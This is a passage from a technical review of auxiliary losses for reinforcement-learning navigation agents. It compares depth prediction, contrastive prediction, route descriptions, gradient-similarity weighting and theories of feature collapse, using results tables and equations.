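After the slow start, the auxiliary losses made learning much faster. The plain agent needed all 40 million steps to reach an SPL of about 0.55. The agent with 16-step contrastive prediction needed 19 million, and the agent with all seven losses on one network needed 12 million. The best agent needed 7 million, which Ye and colleagues describe as a 5.5-fold speed-up.

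The losses clearly improved performance in unseen houses within the training budget. Their effect on the generalisation gap is unknown because there are no matching scores for the 72 training houses. The results also don't show that the losses produce a better final agent, since DD-PPO's colour agent eventually reached an SPL of 0.929 with no auxiliary loss.

### Combining seven losses

Adding more losses to one recurrent network brought diminishing returns. Using all five contrastive horizons raised SPL by 0.024 over the 16-step loss alone, and adding inverse dynamics and temporal distance raised it by only 0.009 more. Ye and colleagues suspected that the losses were competing for the same memory.

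They therefore gave each loss its own smaller GRU, with a shared encoder and about the same total number of parameters. The policy receives a weighted average of the recurrent states $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(n)}$. A linear layer turns the current image features into a vector $q_t$, and attention sets the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big(q_t \cdot h^{(i)}_t / \sqrt{n}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(q_t \cdot h^{(j)}_t / \sqrt{n}\big)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i w_i \, h^{(i)}_t$$

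In the first version, the agent put nearly all its weight on one GRU within half a million steps. Adding a small entropy bonus to spread the weights fixed this and raised the AUC from 0.565 to 0.594.

Attention mostly made learning faster. It raised the AUC from 0.532 to 0.594 compared with putting all seven losses on one network, but raised final SPL only from 0.696 to 0.707. Averaging the seven recurrent states also gave a final SPL of 0.696.

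Much of the final benefit seems to come through the encoder. In one test with the five contrastive losses, Ye and colleagues restricted the policy to the GRU for one-step prediction, while all five losses still trained the encoder. SPL was 0.698, about the same as the 0.695 with learned attention.

The 5.5-fold figure also reflects both the losses and the new architecture. A fair test of the losses would need scores from an agent with seven GRUs, attention and no auxiliary loss. Ye and colleagues trained such an agent to see how its attention varied around a house, but report no score for it. The 3.3-fold speed-up with one recurrent network is the safer estimate of the losses' own effect.

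They repeated the main comparison in Matterport3D buildings, using a harder version of the simulator where agents cannot slide along walls. The agent with attention again beat the plain one, while the agent with all the losses on one network took much longer to overtake it. The results are learning curves without exact figures. They show that the method also works on a second collection of buildings, but not that an agent trained on Gibson can navigate in Matterport3D.

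### Comparing these losses with depth

Ye and colleagues made one direct comparison with depth supervision. They replaced their encoder with one pretrained to estimate depth, from the same family that Sax and colleagues had used, and added no auxiliary loss. They froze this encoder in one version and fine-tuned its last layers in the other. The SPLs were 0.612 and 0.616, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which score belongs to which version.

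The paper reports that neither version "outperforms our baseline". That baseline is the agent with one-step contrastive prediction, which scores 0.628, and the difference is within the error margins. Both versions score well above the plain agent's 0.545. The 16-step loss, at 0.663, has a clearer lead.

So a good self-supervised loss can match or beat a depth-pretrained encoder. This doesn't show that it can match a depth loss used throughout training, because Desai and Lee's agents gained far less from depth pretraining than from keeping the depth loss.

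Desai and Lee's results can't be compared directly with Ye and colleagues', because the two teams used different encoders, turning angles and training lengths. Desai and Lee's depth-loss agent reached an SPL of 0.747 with fewer training steps than Ye and colleagues' best agent, which reached 0.707, but the teams' plain agents also differed, scoring 0.443 and 0.545 respectively. Ye and colleagues report a large effect from the encoder alone, with ResNet18 adding about 0.1 to SPL compared with the simple encoder supplied with Habitat.

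Comparing gains instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. Both teams tested inverse dynamics, which raised SPL by 0.212 in Desai and Lee's experiments and by 0.043 in Ye and colleagues'. If the gain from one kind of loss can vary that much between set-ups, the gap between depth's gain of 0.304 and contrastive prediction's 0.118 could easily be due to the set-up. Inverse dynamics can't be used to put the two sets of results on a common scale either, because the two teams' inverse-dynamics heads receive different inputs.

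Neither team ran a fair comparison, which would train two copies of the same agent, one with a depth head and one with a 16-step contrastive head, in the same houses for the same number of steps.

### Finding objects

In 2021, Ye and colleagues applied the same architecture to ObjectGoal navigation. Their agent had a success rate of 24.5%, compared with 6.2% for the plain DD-PPO agent, but the auxiliary losses account for only a small part of that difference.

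The agent has six auxiliary losses. Two are contrastive losses over 4 and 16 steps, and a third is a related predictive loss over 8 steps. Two others train the agent to predict the actions it took between two views, one as overall proportions and the other action by action. The last, coverage prediction, divides the building into 2.5 m cells and trains the agent to predict how many new ones it will enter over the next 16 steps. To do this perfectly, the agent would have to remember everywhere it had been.

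None of these losses needs depth labels, but the agent has a depth camera, so the experiment can't show whether they replace depth. The agent also receives an exploration reward, object labels, and the share of its view that the goal object fills. The object labels are the correct ones from the dataset during training, but come from a separate recognition network in the main tests.

Ye and colleagues removed some of these parts from a version of the agent that succeeded in 34.4% of validation episodes:

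| Removed | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.4% | 0.096 |
| All six auxiliary losses | 30.4% | 0.066 |
| Share of the view filled by the goal | 20.3% | 0.041 |

Removing one loss at a time lowered success by at most 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The largest drop came from removing coverage prediction. Removing all six losses lowered success by 4 points and cut SPL by nearly a third, so the losses helped the agent take shorter routes more than they helped it find objects. The agent trained without the six losses also had one large recurrent network instead of several small ones, which may explain some of the drop.

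Removing the single number about the goal lowered success by 14 points. Ye and colleagues then tried making the agent predict this number instead of receiving it, and success was 17.7%, slightly lower than when it did neither. The agent quickly learned to predict the number, and the prediction loss fell to nearly zero, but this didn't help it navigate. Predicting depth had worked better than receiving it in the 2016 mazes, but prediction is evidently not always better than input, and an auxiliary loss may do little if the network can solve it too easily.

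### Do these losses reduce overfitting?

Ye and colleagues' ObjectGoal paper is one of the few in this field to report scores in both training and unseen buildings. Each figure for the agents below comes from 300 episodes with correct object labels, and the success rates have margins of about 5.6 points:

| Agent | Success, training | Success, unseen | SPL, training | SPL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
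| Four actions | 50.3% | 43.3% | 0.181 | 0.123 |
| Six actions (can also look up and down) | 56.0% | 58.0% | 0.215 | 0.169 |

Both agents had a lower SPL in unseen buildings, by about a third with four actions and a fifth with six. The six-action agent's learning curves also show moderate overfitting once its training success passes 50%. The paper calls its agents minimally overfit, which is fair for the six-action agent's success rate but not for SPL. For a third agent, which finished its training without the exploration reward, the drop in SPL could be small or large, because two tables give different values for unseen buildings (0.260 and 0.191).

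Imperfect object labels were a bigger problem than unfamiliar buildings. With the recognition network's labels, the six-action agent's success in unseen buildings fell from 58.0% to 30.8%, and it fell even further in the training buildings.

The paper doesn't give training scores for the agent without auxiliary losses, so a small generalisation gap with the losses isn't evidence that the losses reduced it.

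Ye and colleagues do propose a reason why they might. It concerns how long a recurrent network keeps information. They looked for fixed points, which are recurrent states that barely change from one step to the next if the input stays the same. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update is roughly linear:

$$h_{t+1} - h^* \approx J \, (h_t - h^*)$$

A disturbance along an eigenvector of the matrix $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks to $|\lambda|$ times its size at every step. It lasts for about $\tau = |1 / \log |\lambda||$ steps, which is 1.4 steps if $|\lambda|$ is 0.5 and about 100 if it is 0.99. Ye and colleagues counted the eigenvectors with $\tau$ above 10 and called this number the network's memory span.

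The authors compared the GRUs inside six agents. GRUs trained with an auxiliary loss usually had shorter memory spans than those trained without one, and the losses ranked in a fairly consistent order by memory span across agents. Having fewer long-lasting directions should keep the recurrent state on simpler, lower-dimensional paths. The authors suggest that this helps the agent generalise. They base this partly on a similar proposal by neuroscientists about working memory in monkeys.

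The measurements support the first half of this argument, that the choice of loss affects how long a network remembers. The second half is a hypothesis, because Ye and colleagues did not show that agents with shorter memory spans had smaller generalisation gaps. Only three of the six agents contained a GRU without a loss to compare with.

Coverage prediction gave its GRU a longer memory span than training with no auxiliary loss did, yet removing it lowered success more than removing either of the other two losses that were individually removed. The differences in success were small, but if shorter memory were the main benefit, removing coverage prediction should have done the least harm.

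### Predicting a description of the route

The October 2025 paper *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* trains an agent to describe in words what it has just done, such as going past the chairs and stopping near the couch. Reinforcement learning provides no correct descriptions, so the researchers trained a captioning network on 10,819 routes paired with human-written instructions, then used it to label the agent's experience.

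The method does not predict depth, but it still needs depth data, because the captioning network receives depth images and object labels as well as colour images. The researchers also tried descriptions from VideoLLaMA2, a general vision-language model that needs only colour images. These descriptions still improved navigation, but by less.

Their main test was to find an object by its sound, which may stop before the agent arrives. All the tests took place in unseen buildings, some with sounds the agent had heard in training and some with new ones. The paper compares descriptions with six other auxiliary losses on the same agent, over 1,000 episodes each:

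| Auxiliary target | Success, familiar sounds | Success, new sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 24.7% |
| Next action | 33.2% | 23.1% |
| Progress towards the goal | 35.0% | 24.2% |
| Next image | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| Next sound | 34.7% | 23.9% |
| Goal location | 34.5% | 25.7% |
| Goal category | 35.4% | 25.3% |
| Description of future actions | 36.4% | 22.5% |
| Description of past actions | 37.4% | 31.4% |

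In unseen buildings, all six alternatives improved navigation by 1.6 to 3.8 points with familiar sounds, but none clearly helped with new ones. Testing only familiar sounds would have hidden this difference.

Describing past actions was the exception, with a gain of 6.7 points on new sounds. But most of that gain depended on pretraining the agent to describe about 500,000 generated examples before it started to navigate. Without pretraining, success was 34.1% with familiar sounds and 25.1% with new ones, much like the results for the other losses. If the other six losses had no comparable pretraining, the table is stronger evidence for the benefit of pretraining than for the benefit of descriptions.

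Pretraining mattered even more in ObjectGoal navigation. The success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.7% with pretraining and the description loss, but fell to 12.8% with the description loss alone.

### Substitutes for depth labels in 2026

Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleanest recent tests of a self-supervised loss in *NavWAM*, which adapts a pretrained video model to steer a robot towards the place shown in a photograph. They trained the model with and without a loss for predicting the robot's next views, keeping the network, data and number of training steps the same. The error in the planned path eight steps ahead was 0.192 with the loss and 0.262 without it.

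The test covered only 30 episodes, and the model learned from recorded routes instead of reward. Azuma and colleagues offer two explanations: the loss preserves what the video model had already learned, and it makes the model anticipate views that are not yet visible. *FutureNav* (2026) similarly uses three losses about future states to train a model that follows written instructions. The model doesn't need the heads for these losses when the robot is moving.

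Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, measured how much range data adds to a contrastive loss. They pretrained an encoder, froze it and trained a PointGoal policy on top by reinforcement learning, so this is pretraining and not an auxiliary loss. Their tests used seven unseen scenes:

| Encoder training | Success in unseen scenes |
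|---|---|
| Standard contrastive loss on altered copies of an image | 48.4% |
| Matching views of the same layout in different scenes | 50.2% |
| The same, with the policy trained in a scene new to the encoder | 59.9% |
| The same, guided by LiDAR | 63.6% |

LiDAR measures the distance to surrounding objects with a laser. In the last version, the loss uses these distances to identify views with similar geometry, so that the encoder does not push their features far apart. Most of the improvement came without LiDAR, which added 3.7 points, less than the variation of about 8 points between runs.

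The full method also had a much smaller generalisation gap than the standard contrastive loss. The two policies did about equally well in the training scene (83.8% and 82.2%), but the gap was 20 points with the full method and 34 with the standard loss, which is evidence of better generalisation. But the full method relies on a privileged signal of its own. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues needed a simulator to show the same arrangement of obstacles in several different scenes, which a robot's camera can't do.

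Another way round the sensor problem is to get geometry from a pretrained network. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *StageVLN*, trained a model to follow written instructions using only colour images. A frozen geometry model, which had learned from tasks such as estimating depth, processes each image during training, and a loss pulls the navigation model's features $v_n$ towards the geometry model's features $y_n$ at each of $N$ image positions:

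$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ 1 - \cos(P v_n, \, y_n) \big]$$

where $P$ is a small trainable network that matches their dimensions. Two further losses take their targets from the recorded actions. One predicts how far the agent has turned since an earlier image, and the other what share of the route's forward steps it has completed. The robot needs neither the geometry model nor the extra heads once training is over.

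The model succeeded in 56.3% of episodes in unseen buildings. JanusVLN, a larger system that also runs a geometry network during navigation, reached 52.8%. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the effect of the geometry loss, and both learned by imitation. But the approach offers a middle option between depth labels and no depth labels, because a team with only a colour camera can take geometric targets from a network that someone else has trained.

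## How an auxiliary loss changes what the agent learns

Agents have learned to navigate better by predicting depth, future views, their past actions and descriptions of their route. It is still unclear what makes such predictions useful. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the results for pixel control, reward prediction and next-state prediction as mixed, with large gains in some cases and marginal ones in others.

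There are at least four plausible explanations for the gains, and they lead to different predictions about unseen environments:

| Explanation | Effect during training | Prediction for unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| The loss supplies denser gradients early on | The agent learns sooner, and plain agents later catch up | A higher score at a fixed step count, but no advantage at equal training scores |
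| The features keep useful information, such as position or free space | A classifier can read that information from the features more easily | A lasting advantage wherever the same information matters |
| The loss discourages memorising layouts | The training score may not rise at all | A smaller generalisation gap at equal training scores |
| The loss stops features collapsing when reward is sparse | The features stay varied before the first rewards arrive | Large gains where a plain agent never learns, and small ones where reward is frequent |

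More than one of these explanations can apply to the same loss. Denser gradients can't fully explain the benefit of depth prediction, because Desai and Lee's agents lost most of that benefit when the loss was used only to pretrain the encoder. The best evidence that an auxiliary loss reduces memorising comes from Anand and colleagues, who compared agents with equal training scores, although their loss barely helped when there were only ten training levels.

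Echchahed and Castro point out that a representation with too much information can slow learning, while one with too little can rule out the best policy.

### When the gradients conflict

An auxiliary loss can also do harm, because it changes the same parameters that the agent is using to earn reward. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reinforcement-learning loss on the shared parameters, $a$ the gradient of the auxiliary loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One update is

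$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g + \beta a)$$

For small steps, it lowers the reinforcement-learning loss by about

$$\eta\,(g \cdot g + \beta\, g \cdot a)$$

Suppose there are two shared parameters, with main-task gradient $g = (1, 0)$ and auxiliary gradient $a = (-0.5, 1)$. Then $g \cdot a = -0.5$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ and auxiliary weight $\beta$ reduces the main-task loss by $\eta(1 - 0.5\beta)$. Without the auxiliary loss, the reduction is $\eta$. A weight of 1 halves this reduction, a weight of 2 cancels it, and any weight above 2 makes the agent worse at its main task.

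The range of harmless weights also depends on the size of the reward gradient. If $g$ shrinks to $(0.1, 0)$ and $a$ stays the same, the improvement is $\eta(0.01 - 0.05\beta)$, so any weight above 0.2 does harm. An agent that rarely finds reward has a small $g$ most of the time. A fixed weight that works well later in training could therefore outweigh the reward gradient from the agent's first successes, which is one possible explanation for the slow start of the agents in Ye and colleagues' PointGoal experiments.

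This calculation covers only the next update. The auxiliary gradient also changes the second parameter, which the reward gradient currently does not change. That might build a feature the policy will need a thousand updates later, or it might be useless.

Changing the network can reduce the conflict without changing $\beta$. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) puts a small adapter between the shared features and the head that predicts future features. The adapter can do some of the reshaping that the prediction requires, so the shared features are less constrained.

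### Weighting losses by gradient similarity

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed using the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees with the main one. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\cos(g, a) = \frac{g \cdot a}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert}$$

In the simplest version, the update includes $a$ if the cosine is zero or more and drops it otherwise. In the example above, the cosine is $-0.5 / 1.118 \approx -0.45$, so the agent would ignore the auxiliary loss for that update. A second version multiplies $a$ by the cosine when the cosine is positive. Du and colleagues proved that this rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. Their proof does not guarantee speed, and they constructed cases in which the rule slows learning.

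Their main reinforcement-learning test used 1,000 pairs of 15 × 15 gridworlds. In each pair, a teacher agent learned in a world with rewards of 5 and 10 points, and a student then learned in the same world without the 10-point rewards. The auxiliary loss trained the student to imitate the teacher, which helps at first but later leads the student towards the missing rewards. After 10,000 steps, students scored slightly over 1 point with reward alone, about 1 with both losses added together, and about 3 with the cosine rule. When the teacher was perfect, however, adding the losses worked better than the cosine rule, because noisy gradients caused the rule to discard useful guidance.

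An auxiliary loss may have little value even if its gradient has a high cosine similarity with the main task's gradient. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, adding the auxiliary one has the same effect as raising the learning rate. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) therefore suggests that the best auxiliary targets have a cosine between 0 and 1, so that they help the main task and still add something new.

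Lin, Baweja and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Task Weighting for Reinforcement Learning*, learn the weight during training instead. To first order, the main loss after an update changes with $\beta$ at a rate of $-\eta\, g \cdot a$, so their method raises $\beta$ when the gradients agree and lowers it when they conflict. Another version accounts for several updates, since an auxiliary loss may take time to help.

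Both methods depend on a reliable reward gradient. In the published NeurIPS reviews of Lin and colleagues' paper (2019), one reviewer doubted that the method could find good weights when reward is truly sparse. The paper's simulated robot-arm tasks gave a reward of −1 at every step until success, which the reviewer considered a dense signal. The reviewer also objected that the learning curves came from only two runs, and that looking five updates ahead was probably not enough to identify a good auxiliary task. Another reviewer raised their score after the researchers added more Atari results and a comparison with hand-tuned fixed weights.

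### Which predictions help in a water maze

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later tested whether gradient similarity identifies useful losses in a navigation task. It simulates a standard rodent test in which the animal has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. The simulated agent moves around a square arena and receives the colour and distance of the wall along 12 lines of sight. Its only landmark is a poster on the north wall. The researchers trained ten PPO agents with each auxiliary task for 3 million steps.

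| Type of task | Examples | Effect on navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number | Distance to the goal, angle to north, steps left in the episode | Mostly none. Predicting the angle to east helped throughout training |
| Predicting a category | Which wall the agent faces, which quarter of the arena it is in, whether north is to the left or right | Slower early learning but better final policies |
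| Bonus reward | Visiting new parts of the arena, staying near the goal | The exploration bonus sped up early learning |

The last type changes the reward, so it is not strictly an auxiliary loss. The other two use privileged signals from the simulator, namely the agent's true position and heading.

The categorical losses slowed early learning and helped at the end of training, which contradicts the idea that auxiliary losses work only by speeding up early learning. Agents trained with them almost entirely gave up circling the arena to bump into the platform, and more often headed straight for it or for a likely corner. Their network units also responded more consistently to particular places and directions. This fits the explanation that auxiliary losses help the network learn useful information, although the link between these responses and direct routes is only a correlation.

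The researchers suggest that exact numbers were too hard to predict and that categories were closer to the right difficulty. Mirowski and colleagues also found that classifying depth worked better than regressing it.

Gradient similarity did not distinguish the useful losses from the useless ones. At eight points in training, the researchers compared each auxiliary gradient with a low-noise estimate of the reward gradient. The average cosine similarities were small and mostly positive. Those of the categorical losses were close to zero, even though these losses clearly improved the final policies. A rule that multiplied each loss by its cosine similarity would have given the categorical losses almost no weight.

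The auxiliary loss may help partly by compensating for noisy reward gradients. In the main comparison, which used 1,600 steps of experience per update, agents without an auxiliary loss often failed to find the best policy. They did well with 3,200 steps or more. The network also had only 16 units per layer, and *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* reports that predictive losses help most in networks with limited resources.

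All these agents were trained and tested in one arena with a fixed platform and random starting points. Knowing which quarter of that arena they were in would not necessarily help them in a different arena.

### Features that collapse without reward

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, used a simplified mathematical model to study how features change when reward is sparse. The model has a finite number of states and a policy that never changes. The matrix $P$ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, and $R$ holds the expected rewards. The features form a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per state, and the value estimate is $\Phi w$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. The agent learns by moving each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, using exact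 averages instead of samples. The features then change at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \alpha\,(R + \gamma P \Phi w - \Phi w)\,w^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If there is no reward, the agent can make its estimates correct by shrinking $w$ to nearly zero. The right-hand side is then nearly zero too, and the features stop learning.

Next, Lyle and Rowland gave the agent many heads that all predict the same value, each with its own random weights. They kept those weights fixed and considered the limit of infinitely many heads. If reward is zero, and with $\alpha$ scaled appropriately, the features follow

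$$\Phi(t) = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,\Phi(0)$$

If $P$ has real eigenvalues of different sizes, some parts of the features shrink faster than others. The part along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $t = 10$, a part with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 90% of its size, while a part with $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps 0.6%. Mostly, the patterns that remain are those that change slowly as the agent moves, such as which of two rooms it is in. The features therefore pick up the structure of the environment without any reward, but even these patterns eventually shrink to zero.

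Giving each head a different random reward to predict prevents this collapse. With the same assumptions, the features settle at

$$\Phi(\infty) = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} Z$$

where $Z$ is a random matrix whose distribution depends on how the random rewards were drawn. Because $Z$ is not zero, the features don't vanish.

Lyle and Rowland tested this on Atari games with a standard value-learning agent. Random-reward heads generally did well in games with sparse rewards, notably *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also did better than expected in games with frequent rewards, although learning was unstable in *Seaquest*. The results support the collapse explanation, but the gains in games with frequent rewards suggest that the heads have benefits beyond preventing collapse.

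The assumption of fixed head weights matters. When the researchers trained the head weights too, in a small four-room gridworld, one feature at first resembled a smooth pattern that the theory predicts but later became jagged.

Pixel control is close to the losses this theory covers, because its heads learn long-term values for something other than the game's reward. Depth prediction does not estimate values, and Lyle and Rowland left losses that don't to future work. Still, a depth head should offer similar protection. If the features were the same for every view, the head could predict only the average depth in each cell, and its loss would stay high whether or not the agent had found any reward.

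The model can't predict what happens in a new building. Its feature matrix has one row for each known state, so it has no features for a state outside training.

### Predicting features or predicting observations

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, used a similar model to compare two auxiliary losses. In self-prediction, the agent predicts its own features for the next state. In observation reconstruction, it predicts the next observation itself. With $x$ as the current state, written as a row with a single 1, the losses are

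$$L_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\Phi F - [xP\Phi]_{\text{sg}} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\Phi F \Psi - xP \rVert^2$$

Here $F$ predicts the next features and $\Psi$ decodes them into an observation. The mark "sg" means that training treats the target as fixed.

The analysis assumes a fixed policy, equally frequent states and linear networks with $k$ features, fewer than the number of states. It also assumes that $F$ learns much faster than $\Phi$, and for the self-prediction results that the features start out distinct. These are the main results:

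| Situation | Self-prediction | Observation reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The loss trains the features alone | If $P$ has real, positive eigenvalues, only the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest ones can be a stable solution | The features span the top $k$ left singular vectors of $P$ |
| An invertible matrix $O$ changes how states look | The solutions stay the same apart from a change of coordinates | The solutions become the top singular vectors of $O^{-1}PO$, which may be much less useful |
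| The loss is added to value learning | If at most $k$ eigenvectors of $P$ are enough to express the reward, a solution with no value error exists | If those eigenvectors lie outside the top $k$ singular vectors, no solution of the combined loss minimises the value error |

Singular vectors are the best features for an unknown reward, so reconstruction should work better than self-prediction when it alone trains the features. As an auxiliary loss, however, self-prediction should usually work better, because it leaves capacity for the features that the reward requires. The proof shows that a good solution exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

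The difference is clearer when the room contains a distraction. Suppose a door and a lamp change independently, and the reward depends only on the door. At each step the door stays as it is with probability 0.8 and the lamp with probability 0.95. The door's transition matrix then has eigenvalues 1 and 0.6, and the lamp's has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9. Multiplying each door eigenvalue by each lamp eigenvalue gives those of the whole room, which are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.54.

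An agent with two features needs a constant (eigenvalue 1) and the state of the door (eigenvalue 0.6). Reconstruction favours the two largest eigenvalues, 1 and 0.9, so the second feature represents the lamp instead of the door. Adding value learning doesn't fully correct this, because the combined loss is still a compromise. Self-prediction alone also favours the lamp, but when it is combined with value learning, the constant and the door are a possible solution for both losses.

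Voelcker and colleagues then tested neural networks on five small video games, with 30 runs each. As an auxiliary loss, self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five. When either loss trained the features on its own, reconstruction did significantly better, as predicted. But adding distractions did not separate the two losses as the theory suggests. With random noise in the image, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. With two copies of another game in the image, neither loss was clearly better, and in several cases the agents learned nothing.

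*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments but harmful in others. The researchers suspect that it helps the network keep information when the reward is uninformative, which is similar to the collapse explanation.

### Why depth might help where colour hurts

Neither theory covers depth prediction, but the door-and-lamp example suggests why it could work better than reconstructing a colour image, which lowered final scores in the UNREAL experiments. A colour image changes when the door opens or the lamp comes on, whereas a depth image changes only when the door opens. If the agent has to predict only the door, the constant and the door are enough to minimise the auxiliary loss, so the two losses no longer compete for the second feature.

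*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) applies the same principle to agents that learn a model of their environment. It argues that reconstruction gives a rich training signal only if irrelevant detail doesn't drown out the parts of the image that matter, so its method filters the target image before the agent learns to reconstruct it. For navigation, a coarse depth grid can be seen as a ready-made filter of this kind.

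On this account, depth prediction should help most when geometry determines the right action and appearance varies without affecting it, as it does between houses. If agents in such houses relied on features that represent free space instead of wallpaper, their generalisation gap should be smaller. Depth prediction should help less when the agent needs information that the grid leaves out, as Sax and colleagues' crate-finding agents did. In the water maze, the agent's only landmark was a poster, which a depth image would not show.

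A good test of the filter account would be to train two otherwise identical agents, one with depth prediction and one with colour reconstruction, then test both in houses where only the wall textures are new and in houses where only the layouts are new. If the account is right, the depth agent should have its biggest advantage in the houses with new textures. Desai and Lee's comparison can't test this because it did not include colour reconstruction.

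### Describing the agent's state in words

*State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, September 2026) tested a much more explicit target. The method, STRAT, trains an agent to fill in a short text about its position and heading, its goal and current subgoal, its last action and what it is carrying. Most of the labels, including those for the goal and position, are privileged signals from the simulator.

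The agents explored 9 × 9 gridworlds with a 5 × 5 view and received a reward only if they completed the task. Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with an otherwise identical PPO agent on 60 tasks, with ten runs of 10 million steps on each:

| Difficulty | What the task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reaching or holding an object already in the room | Both agents succeed |
| Medium | Making the object first | STRAT does better on all 15 tasks |
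| Hard | Making an object and putting it beside another | STRAT does better on 40% of the tasks, and neither agent solves the rest |
| Hardest | Lining objects up to make a new one | Both agents fail |

The collapse explanation predicts roughly this pattern of no benefit on easy tasks and large gains where the plain agent gets stuck. Nasir's team also measured the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions they use. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while a 99-to-1 split gives about 1.06. STRAT's rank did not collapse and differed greatly from the plain agent's. But the researchers note that such measures also rise when an agent learns to complete its task, so a higher rank could be a result of success as well as a cause.

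The content of the text also mattered. On two medium tasks, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did badly, while those that predicted only their position and last action did well. Removing position from the full text also lowered performance. A dense training signal was therefore not enough for good performance, which supports the idea that the features have to keep particular information. The scores come from the tasks the agents trained on, so they don't show whether that information helps in new ones.

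### Generating the targets automatically

In all of these experiments, people chose what the agent should predict. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) let a second learning agent choose, though for image classification rather than navigation. The main network sorts images into 20 broad categories. A PPO agent invents a finer label for each training image, and the main network trains on both labels. The PPO agent receives a higher reward when the main network has a lower loss on its original task, measured on another batch of training images. A further term encourages the agent to use many different labels.

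| Source of the auxiliary labels | Accuracy on the 20 categories |
|---|---|
| None | 71.9% |
| Human-made subcategories | 75.5% |
| Labels learned by differentiating through the main network's training (MAXL) | 76.0% |
| Labels chosen by reinforcement learning | 76.2% |

The automatic labels matched or slightly beat the human ones, and having any of these auxiliary labels mattered far more than how they were made. In another version, the PPO agent also chose a weight from 1/32 to 32 for each image's auxiliary label, which improved the results further.

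The experiment had no environments to explore, so at most it shows a benefit on new images from familiar categories. Applying the method to navigation would be harder. A classifier's loss on a batch of images is quick to measure, but testing whether an auxiliary target has improved an agent takes many episodes. To favour targets that help in new buildings, the reward would also have to come from buildings outside the agent's training set, and researchers would need a third set of buildings for the final test.
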